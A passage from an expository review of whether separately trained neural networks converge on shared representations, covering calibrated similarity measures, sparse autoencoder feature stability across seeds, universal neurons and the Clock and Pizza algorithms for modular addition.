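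One mathematical argument about where convergence would end starts with a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. Under idealised conditions, the dot product of two observations' vectors comes to equal their pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If dogs and leads each appear in 5 per cent of moments and appear together in 1 per cent, they co-occur four times as often as chance would give, so their pointwise mutual information is $\ln 4\approx 1.39$. If every image and every sentence corresponded to exactly one event, these frequencies would be the same in both modalities, and so would the dot products. Huh and colleagues tested this on colours. Similarities computed from how colours co-occur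 in photographs arranged them in roughly the same way as language models did, and both arrangements resembled human colour perception.

The one-to-one condition fails for most real data. For example, a picture can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description can't convey everything about watching a solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues accept this, and suggest that models will agree only as far as their inputs share information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions gave higher overlap. Equal dot products also imply equal distances, so the argument predicts a shared metric geometry, but the experiments mostly measured only neighbours.

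### Scores that rise with width and depth

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width. If two representations are independent, the true covariance between any neuron in one and any neuron in the other is zero, but in a sample of $n$ inputs each measured covariance is slightly off zero. CKA squares these errors and adds them up over every pair of neurons, so they cannot cancel. For uncorrelated neurons with unit variance, in layers of widths $d_X$ and $d_Y$, the expected total is

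$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_X d_Y}{n-1}$$

where $C$ is the table of measured covariances. Dividing by CKA's denominator leaves a chance score of order $d/n$ when both layers have width $d$.

When $d$ is not small compared with $n$, the denominator grows too, and the chance score for independent Gaussian activations is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that gives 0.43 for layers of 768 neurons and 0.80 for layers of 4,096. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower, but the scores still tend to rise with width. Neighbour overlap has a chance score of $k/(n-1)$ at any width, because at chance an item's $k$ neighbours in one model are no more likely than any other items to be its neighbours in the other. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

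When two networks are scored by their most similar pair of layers, deeper networks tend to score higher by chance because they have more pairs to compare. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, while models with 25 and 40 layers have 1,000. Suppose unrelated layers score 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 would average about 0.150 and the best of 1,000 about 0.165. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum over $M$ pairs exceeds the average chance score by at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$, where $\sigma$ describes the spread of the chance scores.

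More capable models tend to be wider and deeper than weaker ones. Raw similarity could therefore rise with capability even if no two models shared any structure.

### Null calibration step by step

Gröger and colleagues' version of null calibration, which scores the two tables again after shuffling their pairing, has four steps.

1. Compute the score $s_{\text{obs}}$ with the correct pairing, and choose a significance level $\alpha$, usually 0.05.
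2. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that image 1 might be paired with caption 517, and compute the score again. Repeat this $K$ times.
3. Sort the $K$ shuffled scores together with $s_{\text{obs}}$ from lowest to highest. The threshold $\tau$ is the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$. With 200 shuffles and $\alpha=0.05$, it is the 191st of 201.
4. Rescale the score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

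$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

The calibration can be checked by hand on the four inputs from the comparison of measures. Their activities were 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one network and 0, 1, 10 and 100 in the other, and linear CKA was 0.90. Four items have 24 possible orders, so the 23 wrong ones can serve as the shuffles. The threshold is the score at position $\lceil 0.95\times 24\rceil=23$, the second-highest of the 24, which is 0.894. It comes from swapping the inputs with activities 0 and 1 in one network, which has little effect because the activity of 100 is so much larger. The calibrated CKA is therefore $(0.898-0.894)/(1-0.894)\approx 0.04$. Neighbour overlap with $k=1$ is 1 for the correct order and lower for every other order, so it stays at 1 after calibration.

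With only four inputs, a calibrated score near zero is weak evidence of anything. In larger samples, calibration is mainly useful for comparing models of different widths. Suppose a narrow language model has a CKA of 0.40 with a vision model, a wide one has a CKA of 0.62 with the same vision model, and their thresholds are 0.16 and 0.48. The calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.27, so the wide model's apparent lead came entirely from its higher threshold.

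When the reported score is a maximum over layers, the shuffled scores have to be maxima too. For each shuffle, the investigator applies the same shuffle to all the layers of one model, recomputes the score for every pair of layers, and keeps the highest. Gröger and colleagues tested this on pairs of artificial models whose layers were independent random noise. The best raw CKA was higher for 128-layer models than for two-layer ones. Calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum left some of this inflation, and calibrating the maximum itself removed it.

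### What remained after calibration

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the 2024 comparison on the same 1,024 image–caption pairs, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs in total. For each measure, they correlated the score with the language models' ranking by capability. After calibration, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap and near 0.87 for CKNNA.

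Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the distances between nearby items match across networks. They used a version of CKA that responds almost only to close pairs but still depends on how close they are, and found no alignment after calibration. They concluded that networks are converging on shared neighbours rather than a shared geometry, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, which implies it.

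The main 2024 result still holds after the correction, because Huh and colleagues measured neighbour overlap. The correction undermines the stronger interpretation that the whole geometry converges, although a correlation of 0.45 still indicates a weaker trend. The 204 pairs are not independent, as with pairs of training runs, and the evidence about capability comes from just 12 language models in three families. In a comparison of language models with video models, calibrated neighbour overlap also rose with capability while calibrated CKA did not, but only for the larger video models.

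### Which items are linked, and how far apart

You, Jang and colleagues (September 2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and records only which items are near each other, while CKA covers all the items and depends on numerical similarities. The difference between the two measures' results could come from the scale or from the use of numbers, so they built four measures that vary these separately.

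| Scale | Which items are linked | Which items are linked, and how far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Neighbour overlap | Neighbour overlap, with each shared neighbour weighted by how well its distances match |
| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap, with each shared link weighted in the same way |

To build a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items, go through the pairs of items from closest to farthest and add a link whenever it joins two groups that are still separate. A tree on $n$ items has $n-1$ links. If $T_X$ and $T_Y$ are the sets of links in the two models, the overlap is

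$$\frac{|T_X\cap T_Y|}{n-1}$$

Spanning-tree overlap ignores link lengths but reflects how distant groups connect. Suppose one network places items A to F at positions 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21 on a line, and another places the pair E and F between the other two pairs. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so neighbour overlap with $k=1$ is 1. The spanning trees share the three links within pairs but not the two between pairs, so their overlap is $3/5$.

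After calibration, all 204 pairs of models agreed significantly on both neighbour overlap and spanning-tree overlap. Both measures generally rose with capability, and their rank correlation across the pairs was 0.968. You et al. take these results as evidence that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the global arrangement.

Some correlation is expected, because the two measures overlap by construction. If no two distances are equal, the minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. At most two items can share such a link, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links in these trees join an item to its nearest neighbour. Spanning-tree agreement must therefore partly reflect local agreement. A score based only on the links between groups would test global structure better.

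For the versions that use distances, You and colleagues first divided each model's distances by a typical large distance, the 90th percentile. A link that the two models share, with lengths $\tilde D_X$ and $\tilde D_Y$, then gets the weight

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X-\log \tilde D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is a tolerance, unrelated to the calibration threshold, and a smaller $\tau$ requires a closer match. The table gives the average calibrated agreement as a percentage of its value when distances are ignored. It also gives the weight of a link whose two lengths differ by 10 per cent.

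| Tolerance $\tau$ | Weight if lengths differ by 10 per cent | Neighbour overlap retained | Spanning-tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Such a decline is unavoidable because a stricter tolerance lowers every weight. The rise with capability also flattened at both scales as the tolerance shrank, which is more informative. More capable models agreed more on which items are linked, but not on the exact lengths of the links. The figures in the first two rows are roughly what one would expect if shared links typically differed in length by 10 to 20 per cent, so the models' distances were not very different where their links coincided.

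Local and global agreement differed only under the strictest tolerances. At $\tau=0.0001$, 89.7 per cent of the model pairs still had significant local agreement, while 40.2 per cent had significant agreement between their spanning trees. The decline was similar when You and colleagues replaced straight-line distances with distances adjusted to the local shape of the data, and when they compared 143 pairs of video and text models. They acknowledge that spanning trees capture only one form of global structure.

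### What shuffling the pairs cannot rule out

Shuffling breaks the link between images and their captions but leaves each model's activations unchanged. A calibrated score above zero is therefore good evidence that the agreement does not come from width, sample size, the search over layers or the overall shape of either representation. The score doesn't identify which shared property produces the agreement, because calibration does not remove agreement based on anything an image has in common with its caption, even a broad topic.

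As with Laakso and Cottrell's colour categories, broad topics alone could produce much of the agreement, even scores as high as those reported in 2024. Suppose that two models sort the 1,024 items into the same 16 categories of 64 and agree on nothing else, so that each picks an item's ten neighbours at random from the 63 others in its category. Their expected overlap is $10/63\approx 0.16$, the same as the highest score that Huh and colleagues reported. Shuffling all the items gives a baseline of about 0.01, so calibration would barely lower this score. Shuffling only within categories would give a baseline of 0.16 and a calibrated score near zero, but the investigator would have to know the categories. Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantee assumes that items are interchangeable, and that if the items come in groups, the shuffles must respect the groups.

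Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, used larger collections of items to test whether vision and language models agree on finer distinctions. With only 1,024 items, an image's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, because the set may contain nothing closer. With millions, a vision model might place a photograph of a car next to other cars in the same pose, while a language model places its caption next to captions about the same make of car. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for their neighbours in the larger collections, using DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA.

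As the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million items, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k=10$ and from 0.058 to 0.001 at $k=1$. Correcting for chance barely changed these figures. Overlap between models of the same modality stayed stable, so the measure alone does not explain the fall. When Koepke and colleagues set $k$ to 1 per cent of the collection's size, the overlap between vision and language models also stayed stable.

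They conclude that the two modalities share only coarse structure. They also consider the "local" agreement in Gröger et al.'s results coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1 per cent of the collection. You et al. used the same 1,024 pairs, so the objection applies equally to their spanning trees.

Despite the fall in overlap to 0.008, the models might agree on much finer distinctions than the small test could detect, while still disagreeing about most of an item's closest neighbours. In the simplified picture of equal categories, an overlap of 0.135 among 1,024 items corresponds to about 14 categories. An overlap of 0.008 among 15 million items corresponds to about 12,000 categories, since each item would then have about 1,250 candidates for its ten neighbours.

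The tendency for more capable models to agree more, which both hypotheses depend on, also looks weaker than it did in 2024. Koepke and colleagues found that this trend levels off for recent language models even in the original test, and is much weaker in a collection of a million items. Detailed captions did not produce fine-grained agreement either.

### Do robust networks resemble one another more?

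Some researchers have looked for agreement by restricting the solutions training can find, rather than by making networks larger. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give the wrong answer. Adversarial training adds such examples to the training data, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the changes. Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks made robust this way learn similar representations regardless of architecture or random initialization. Their evidence came from image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and much of it used CKA.

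In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) repeated the test with four similarity measures and three datasets, comparing networks of different architectures at the same $\epsilon$. On the full ImageNet, the last hidden layers became more similar by all four measures as $\epsilon$ rose. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the Jaccard neighbour score correlated significantly with robustness.

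They also checked whether the networks responded to the same image features. They altered a picture from a different class than the target image until one network's activation vector for it nearly matched that network's vector for the target. The altered picture then contained mainly the features that this network used, so a second network that relied on other features would represent it differently from the target. On these pictures, robust networks agreed more in both representations and predictions, on every dataset where the researchers reported each comparison.

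On ordinary images, however, robust networks chose the same class less often as $\epsilon$ rose. By three of the four measures, the networks' representations on the full ImageNet were more similar for images they classified differently than for images they classified alike, so the disagreements did not come from images that the networks represented differently.

Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classifier. They removed it from the robust ImageNet networks and trained a new linear classifier on each network's last hidden layer. The new classifiers were less accurate, which would normally reduce agreement, but they agreed more often than the original ones did, except in comparisons involving the weak ResNet18. Similar hidden layers therefore do not guarantee similar answers, because the final classifiers can differ.

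### Text, sound, odour and brain recordings

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) reviewed studies of text, images, sound, odours and brain activity, and argued that independently produced embeddings (representations as lists of numbers) share an invariant structure of meaning. They distinguish this claim from several others often conflated with it in discussions of the Platonic hypothesis: that the amount of shared structure is growing, that the structure is accurate, that its accuracy is improving, and that it reflects the fundamental nature of reality. They defend only the existence of shared structure and reject the claim about fundamental reality. Shared structure can be shown to exist without showing that it increases with capability, so the dispute over whether that trend has levelled off does not affect their claim.

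Some of the studies in the review compare relations directly. He and colleagues recorded electrical brain responses while people listened to stories and used them to build a similarity matrix of the words. This matrix correlated at about 0.057 with one from a model that gives each word a fixed vector, and at 0.086 with one from a model that takes context into account. Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgements from people and two AI models about which of several objects was the odd one out. The 66-dimensional representations derived from the human and model judgements aligned closely. Agreement varies a great deal with the material, and correlations below 0.1 leave most of the structure unexplained, although noise in the brain recordings lowers them.

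Other studies fit a map from one set of vectors to another. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a linear map between GPT-2's vectors and recordings from a language area of the brain, and used it to predict responses to words left out of the fitting. Murugaboopathy and colleagues compared satellite images of neighbourhoods with descriptions that a language model wrote from memory, and found a median cosine similarity of about 0.60 after canonical correlation analysis. Some studies match embeddings without any paired items, which is a stricter test than either of these.

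Ramidi and Scharp take the success of simple maps as a sign that the spaces have nearly the same structure. That follows if the map is a rotation, but a general linear map can change which items are nearest neighbours, as in the rescaled copying network.

The review also lists ways networks could agree without any invariant structure of meaning. Many training objectives pull matching examples together and spread the rest evenly over a sphere, which gives separate networks similar geometries. People also shape the data, since cameras record the light that human eyes detect, microphones record the frequencies that human ears hear, and people choose what to photograph and write about. Ramidi and Scharp think the shared structure comes from patterns in human experience that appear in every kind of data people make. If so, models trained on images and text would agree even if neither had captured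 anything about the world beyond how people encounter it.

More data from the same sources cannot separate these explanations. Ramidi and Scharp suggest using simulated worlds, in which researchers decide what exists and then generate pictures, sounds and descriptions from it. Researchers could then train separate networks on each kind of data and compare them with the known structure and with each other. They could also add noise to one modality or remove part of its coverage to see when the agreement breaks down.

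## Features and algorithms recovered from separate training runs

A similarity score compares whole layers. Interpretability researchers usually want to break a layer into features or the steps of an algorithm, and to know whether another training run produced the same parts. If the parts differ, the two networks may have learned different things, or the tool may have broken them down differently. Many of these tools are themselves networks that start from random weights, so they can give different results on the same network. Running the tool twice on one network measures this variation. Without that measurement, researchers can't tell whether a difference between two networks comes from the networks or the tool.

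### Sparse autoencoders and their seeds

Single neurons make awkward parts because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it in two steps:

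$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a list $z$ of nonnegative feature strengths. The decoder holds one direction per feature, multiplies each direction by the feature's strength, and adds up the results to get $\hat h$, an approximation of $h$. Training reduces the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat h$. In the original version, it also reduces the sum of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero. TopK SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths. The main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues uses a dictionary of 16,384 features and describes each GPT-2 activation vector with 64 of them.

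Two SAEs may list the same features in a different order, so a researcher has to match them before comparing. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two feature directions. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. A simpler method, which Li and colleagues also tried on neurons, lets several features share a counterpart. If features A1 and A2 have cosines of 0.95 and 0.80 with B1, and both are nearly at right angles to B2, the simpler method finds a good match for both, but one-to-one matching finds a good match only for A1. In practice the two methods give nearly the same results.

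Most studies count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Such matches almost never happen by chance, since two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, and even the closest of 16,384 random candidates would have a cosine below 0.2. But the threshold is lenient, because it allows directions up to 46 degrees apart.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the SAE's random seed. Their strict matching rule counted two features as shared only if the encoder and decoder directions both paired them, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the sixth layer of the language model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. Two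 with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description was scored as accurate in an automatic test. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE decomposes the activations in a useful way, but does not list the features the network "truly" uses.

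### The effect of dictionary size

The shared fraction depends heavily on dictionary size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector.

| Features in dictionary | Active per text | Matched across seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
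| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of matched features falls, but their number rises almost fortyfold, so a large dictionary contains far more repeatable features than a small one, along with many that don't repeat. The number of active features also doubles in the last row, which probably accounts for some of the fall. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing the number of active features from 32 to 64 at a fixed dictionary size cut the share of highly repeatable features from 62 to 52 per cent. Peng and colleagues' percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, because Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

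Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used an SAE with only 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types. Over five seeds, an average of 93.3 per cent of the features matched, with a mean cosine of 0.886. They take this as evidence that the activations determine the categories. The result is good evidence that the seed doesn't determine them, but repeatability alone doesn't show that the network uses these 15 directions. Principal components also repeat on the same data, yet few researchers regard them as a network's natural parts.

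Peng and colleagues offer an explanation for the pattern. They assume that each activation vector is an exact sum of a few "atomic" features, and that no small set of these features is close to redundant. They prove that if the inputs also combine the features in enough ways, any equally economical dictionary contains the same features, possibly in a different order. A dictionary too small for all the features should then recover the most common ones, whatever its seed, and fill its remaining places less predictably. Consistent with this, about 70 per cent of the features in their dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, and common features were more likely to persist.

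The proof guarantees much less than the experiments found. If the frequency of the atoms falls as the inverse square of their rank, the number of atoms guaranteed grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, which is 181 for a dictionary of 32,768 atoms. The proof also assumes that training gets close to the best possible dictionary, which is doubtful because Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima in SAE training.

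### Unstable features in subspaces that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 layer, enough to estimate how often each feature reappears. They call a feature stable if it has a match in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it has one in at most 5 per cent. The proportions of stable and unstable features vary with the method used to keep the number of active features low.

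| Type of SAE | Average active features | Variance reproduced | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The type of sparse autoencoder whose features recur most consistently across training runs also reproduces the activations least accurately. Longer training improved consistency only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens (pieces of text).

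Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a random set of stable features and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Switching off the unstable features barely changed how well the SAE reconstructed the activations or how well GPT-2 predicted the next token from the reconstruction, while switching off the stable ones worsened both much more. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words.

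Their explanation is that many unstable features lie in a region of activation space that every SAE finds but divides up differently. Suppose one SAE has three features in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has three in the same plane, at 60°, 180° and 300°. The nearest directions are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so no feature has a match. Yet both SAEs can describe every point in the plane equally well. For example, the first SAE represents a point at 30° and distance 1 from the centre with strengths of 1.15 at 0° and 0.58 at 120°, and the second represents it with strengths of 1.15 at 60° and 0.58 at 300°.

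They tested the mechanism on artificial data with 100 known features, of which 20 lay in one plane and 80 did not. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but a feature learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The theorem of Peng and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because any three directions in one plane are linearly dependent. Deciding between the two accounts therefore depends on how often real features crowd together in this way.

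In the GPT-2 SAEs, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as for its own. This is weaker evidence of a shared region than it seems, because by one measure the unstable features spread over about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, and a subspace that large would also capture about 60 per cent of the squared length of random directions. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises from such a region.

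As a control, they trained the same SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost no features were stable, but automatic feature descriptions could still score well, so a convincing description is not evidence that a feature will reappear. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures of stability: the average best cosine, the share of features whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter count.

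### Neurons and features shared by separate networks

Neurons are part of the network, so comparing them requires no second tool with its own random seed. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed. They recorded each neuron's activity over 100 million tokens, then found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models. As a baseline, they repeated the search after replacing the other model's neurons with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer. They called a neuron universal if its average highest correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

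By this rule, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 model were universal, and the share was between 1 and 5 per cent in every model studied. Universal neurons were usually inactive, had large weights and had a clear meaning. Some responded to words beginning with a particular letter, others to a comma just before the current token or to medical text. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that they appear early in training and that over 80 per cent remain universal at later checkpoints. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse, though neurons with large weights would be expected to matter more than average.

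The low percentage may understate how much the models share. A feature could be spread over several neurons in one model and over different ones in another, so it would recur without any neuron recurring. SAEs can find such features, but they bring back the second source of variation.

Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with 131,072 features trained on two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron. The models' activation vectors differ in length (3,072 and 4,096), so their feature directions can't be compared by cosine similarity. Peng and colleagues instead matched features by how closely their activities correlated over the same texts. About 11,000 features, or 8 per cent, matched at a correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 matched at 0.5. The matches included specific features, such as those for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and the half-angle identities of trigonometry. Measuring how much of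 the remaining 92 per cent reflects differences between the models would require the same correlation test on two SAEs of this size trained on one model. In the cosine test, two SAEs a quarter of this size, both trained on Gemini, failed to match on 45 per cent of their features.

Coarser structure appears to recur more readily than individual features. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four language models trained from different seeds, using maps that place tokens according to how each model's components respond to them. The overall shape of the map and the way tokens cluster on it were very similar across the four models. But during training, a group of spacing tokens separated from the main body of the map in only two of them.

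### Modular addition as a worked case

Nobody knows the right list of features for a language model, but modular addition is simple enough for researchers to work out the whole algorithm. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed modulus $n$, as on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a small Transformer trained on this task and found that it turns addition into rotation. Each number $t$ becomes a point on a circle at the angle $360^\circ\times f t/n$, where the whole number $f$ is the frequency. With $n=12$ and $f=1$, this is an ordinary clock. The number 10 sits at 300°, with coordinates $(0.5,\,-0.87)$, and 3 sits at 90°, with coordinates $(0,\,1)$. Two identities from trigonometry give the coordinates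 of the summed angle:

$$\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B$$
$$\sin(A+B)=\sin A\cos B+\cos A\sin B$$

For 10 and 3, they give $0+0.87=0.87$ and $0+0.5=0.5$, the coordinates of the point at 30°, which is the position of 1. The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by the cosine of the angle between this point and the position of $c$. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 each get 0.87.

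With frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 1, scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, 0 and 2, and the gap almost vanishes with larger moduli. Using several frequencies widens the gap. At frequency 5, consecutive numbers are 150° apart on the circle, so 0 and 2 are now far from 1 and score −0.87. Adding the scores from frequencies 1 and 5 gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight frequencies.

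### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this algorithm the Clock and show that similar networks can use another. The Clock has to multiply coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other, which a Transformer's attention mechanism can do. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention to weight both inputs equally, their network still put the numbers on circles, but it took the midpoint of the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and each answer has its own line. Finding the nearest line amounts to finding which slice of a pizza the midpoint lies in, and ReLU neurons can do this without multiplication. The table shows both algorithms in idealised form, with one frequency, on a 12-hour clock.

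| Inputs | Right answer | Clock: combined point | Pizza: midpoint | Clock: score of right answer | Pizza: score of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 3 | 1 | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.25, 0.07) | 1 | 0.26 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.93, 0.25) | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | (−0.50, −0.87) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | (0.50, −0.87) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

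The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, where $w$ is the angle between successive numbers. It falls to zero when the inputs are opposite each other, as 1 and 7 are, because their midpoint is then the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. A network can compensate by using other frequencies, at which the same two numbers are not opposite.

The algorithms also give the inputs different neighbours. In the Clock, the pair (0, 1) lands on the same point as (10, 3), which has the same answer, and lies 0.52 from (0, 0). In the Pizza, it lies 0.71 from (10, 3) and only 0.26 from (0, 0), so its nearer neighbour has a different answer. A neighbour measure applied at this stage would show a difference between the two networks, although both add correctly.

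Zhong and colleagues devised tests to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza in networks trained with a modulus of 59. One measures whether the score of the right answer varies with the difference between the inputs, as it should in the Pizza. On a scale where low values suggest the Pizza and high values the Clock, the network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention 0.85. When only one circle was left in the inputs of the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its answer scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. As the strength of attention or the width of the network was changed gradually, networks switched sharply from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and a few didn't put the numbers on circles at all.

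### Which frequencies a network learns

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied how much networks vary when they learn the same kind of algorithm. They extended the task from modular addition to any finite group, a set of operations that can be carried out in sequence, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. In their proposed algorithm, the network turns each operation into a matrix, multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and gives the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product. Each group has a fixed list of suitable sets of matrices, called irreducible representations. For modular addition these are rotations, one set for each frequency, so the Fourier solution is a special case.

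Chughtai and colleagues' networks consistently used sets of matrices from this list, but which sets they learned, how many and in what order varied with the random seed. In one network trained to combine reorderings, two sets accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the output scores. Chughtai and colleagues use the term weak universality for networks that share the same principles but implement them with a somewhat arbitrary selection of parts. Strong universality, in which the same features and circuits recur, did not hold.

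With a modulus of 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and about 3.8 million ways to select five of them. If each network's five frequencies were random, two networks would share 0.45 frequencies on average. Networks that learn different frequencies can also place different inputs next to each other. On a 12-hour clock, 0 lies next to 1 and 11 at frequency 1, but next to 5 and 7 at frequency 5. However, renaming every number $t$ in one circle as $5t$ (mod 12) would make the two circles identical.

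### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions as Chughtai and colleagues, but found a different mechanism, based on subsets of the group called cosets. McCracken and colleagues argue that, for modular addition, the apparently different solutions are versions of one algorithm, which they relate to the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

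By the Chinese remainder theorem, if $n$ is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, then the remainders on division by those factors determine a whole number below $n$. For example, 12 is 3 times 4. To add 10 and 3 modulo 12, divide the sum by 3 and by 4, which leaves a remainder of 1 each time. The first remainder leaves the candidates 1, 4, 7 and 10, and the second leaves 1, 5 and 9, so the answer is 1, the only number on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that differ by multiples of a fixed step.

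A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. A neuron that follows a cosine wave is active on one of these sets. On the 12-hour clock, a neuron centred on 1 is active for 11, 0, 1, 2 and 3 at frequency 1, and for 3, 8, 1, 6 and 11 at frequency 5. Both sets contain 1, 3 and 11, and 1 has the highest total activation. The Clock and the Pizza compute these waves in different ways, but the rest of the template is the same.

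The account makes a prediction about the number of frequencies. Suppose a network picks $m$ of them at random, and the score of each answer is the sum of $m$ cosines. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer then beats every other by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

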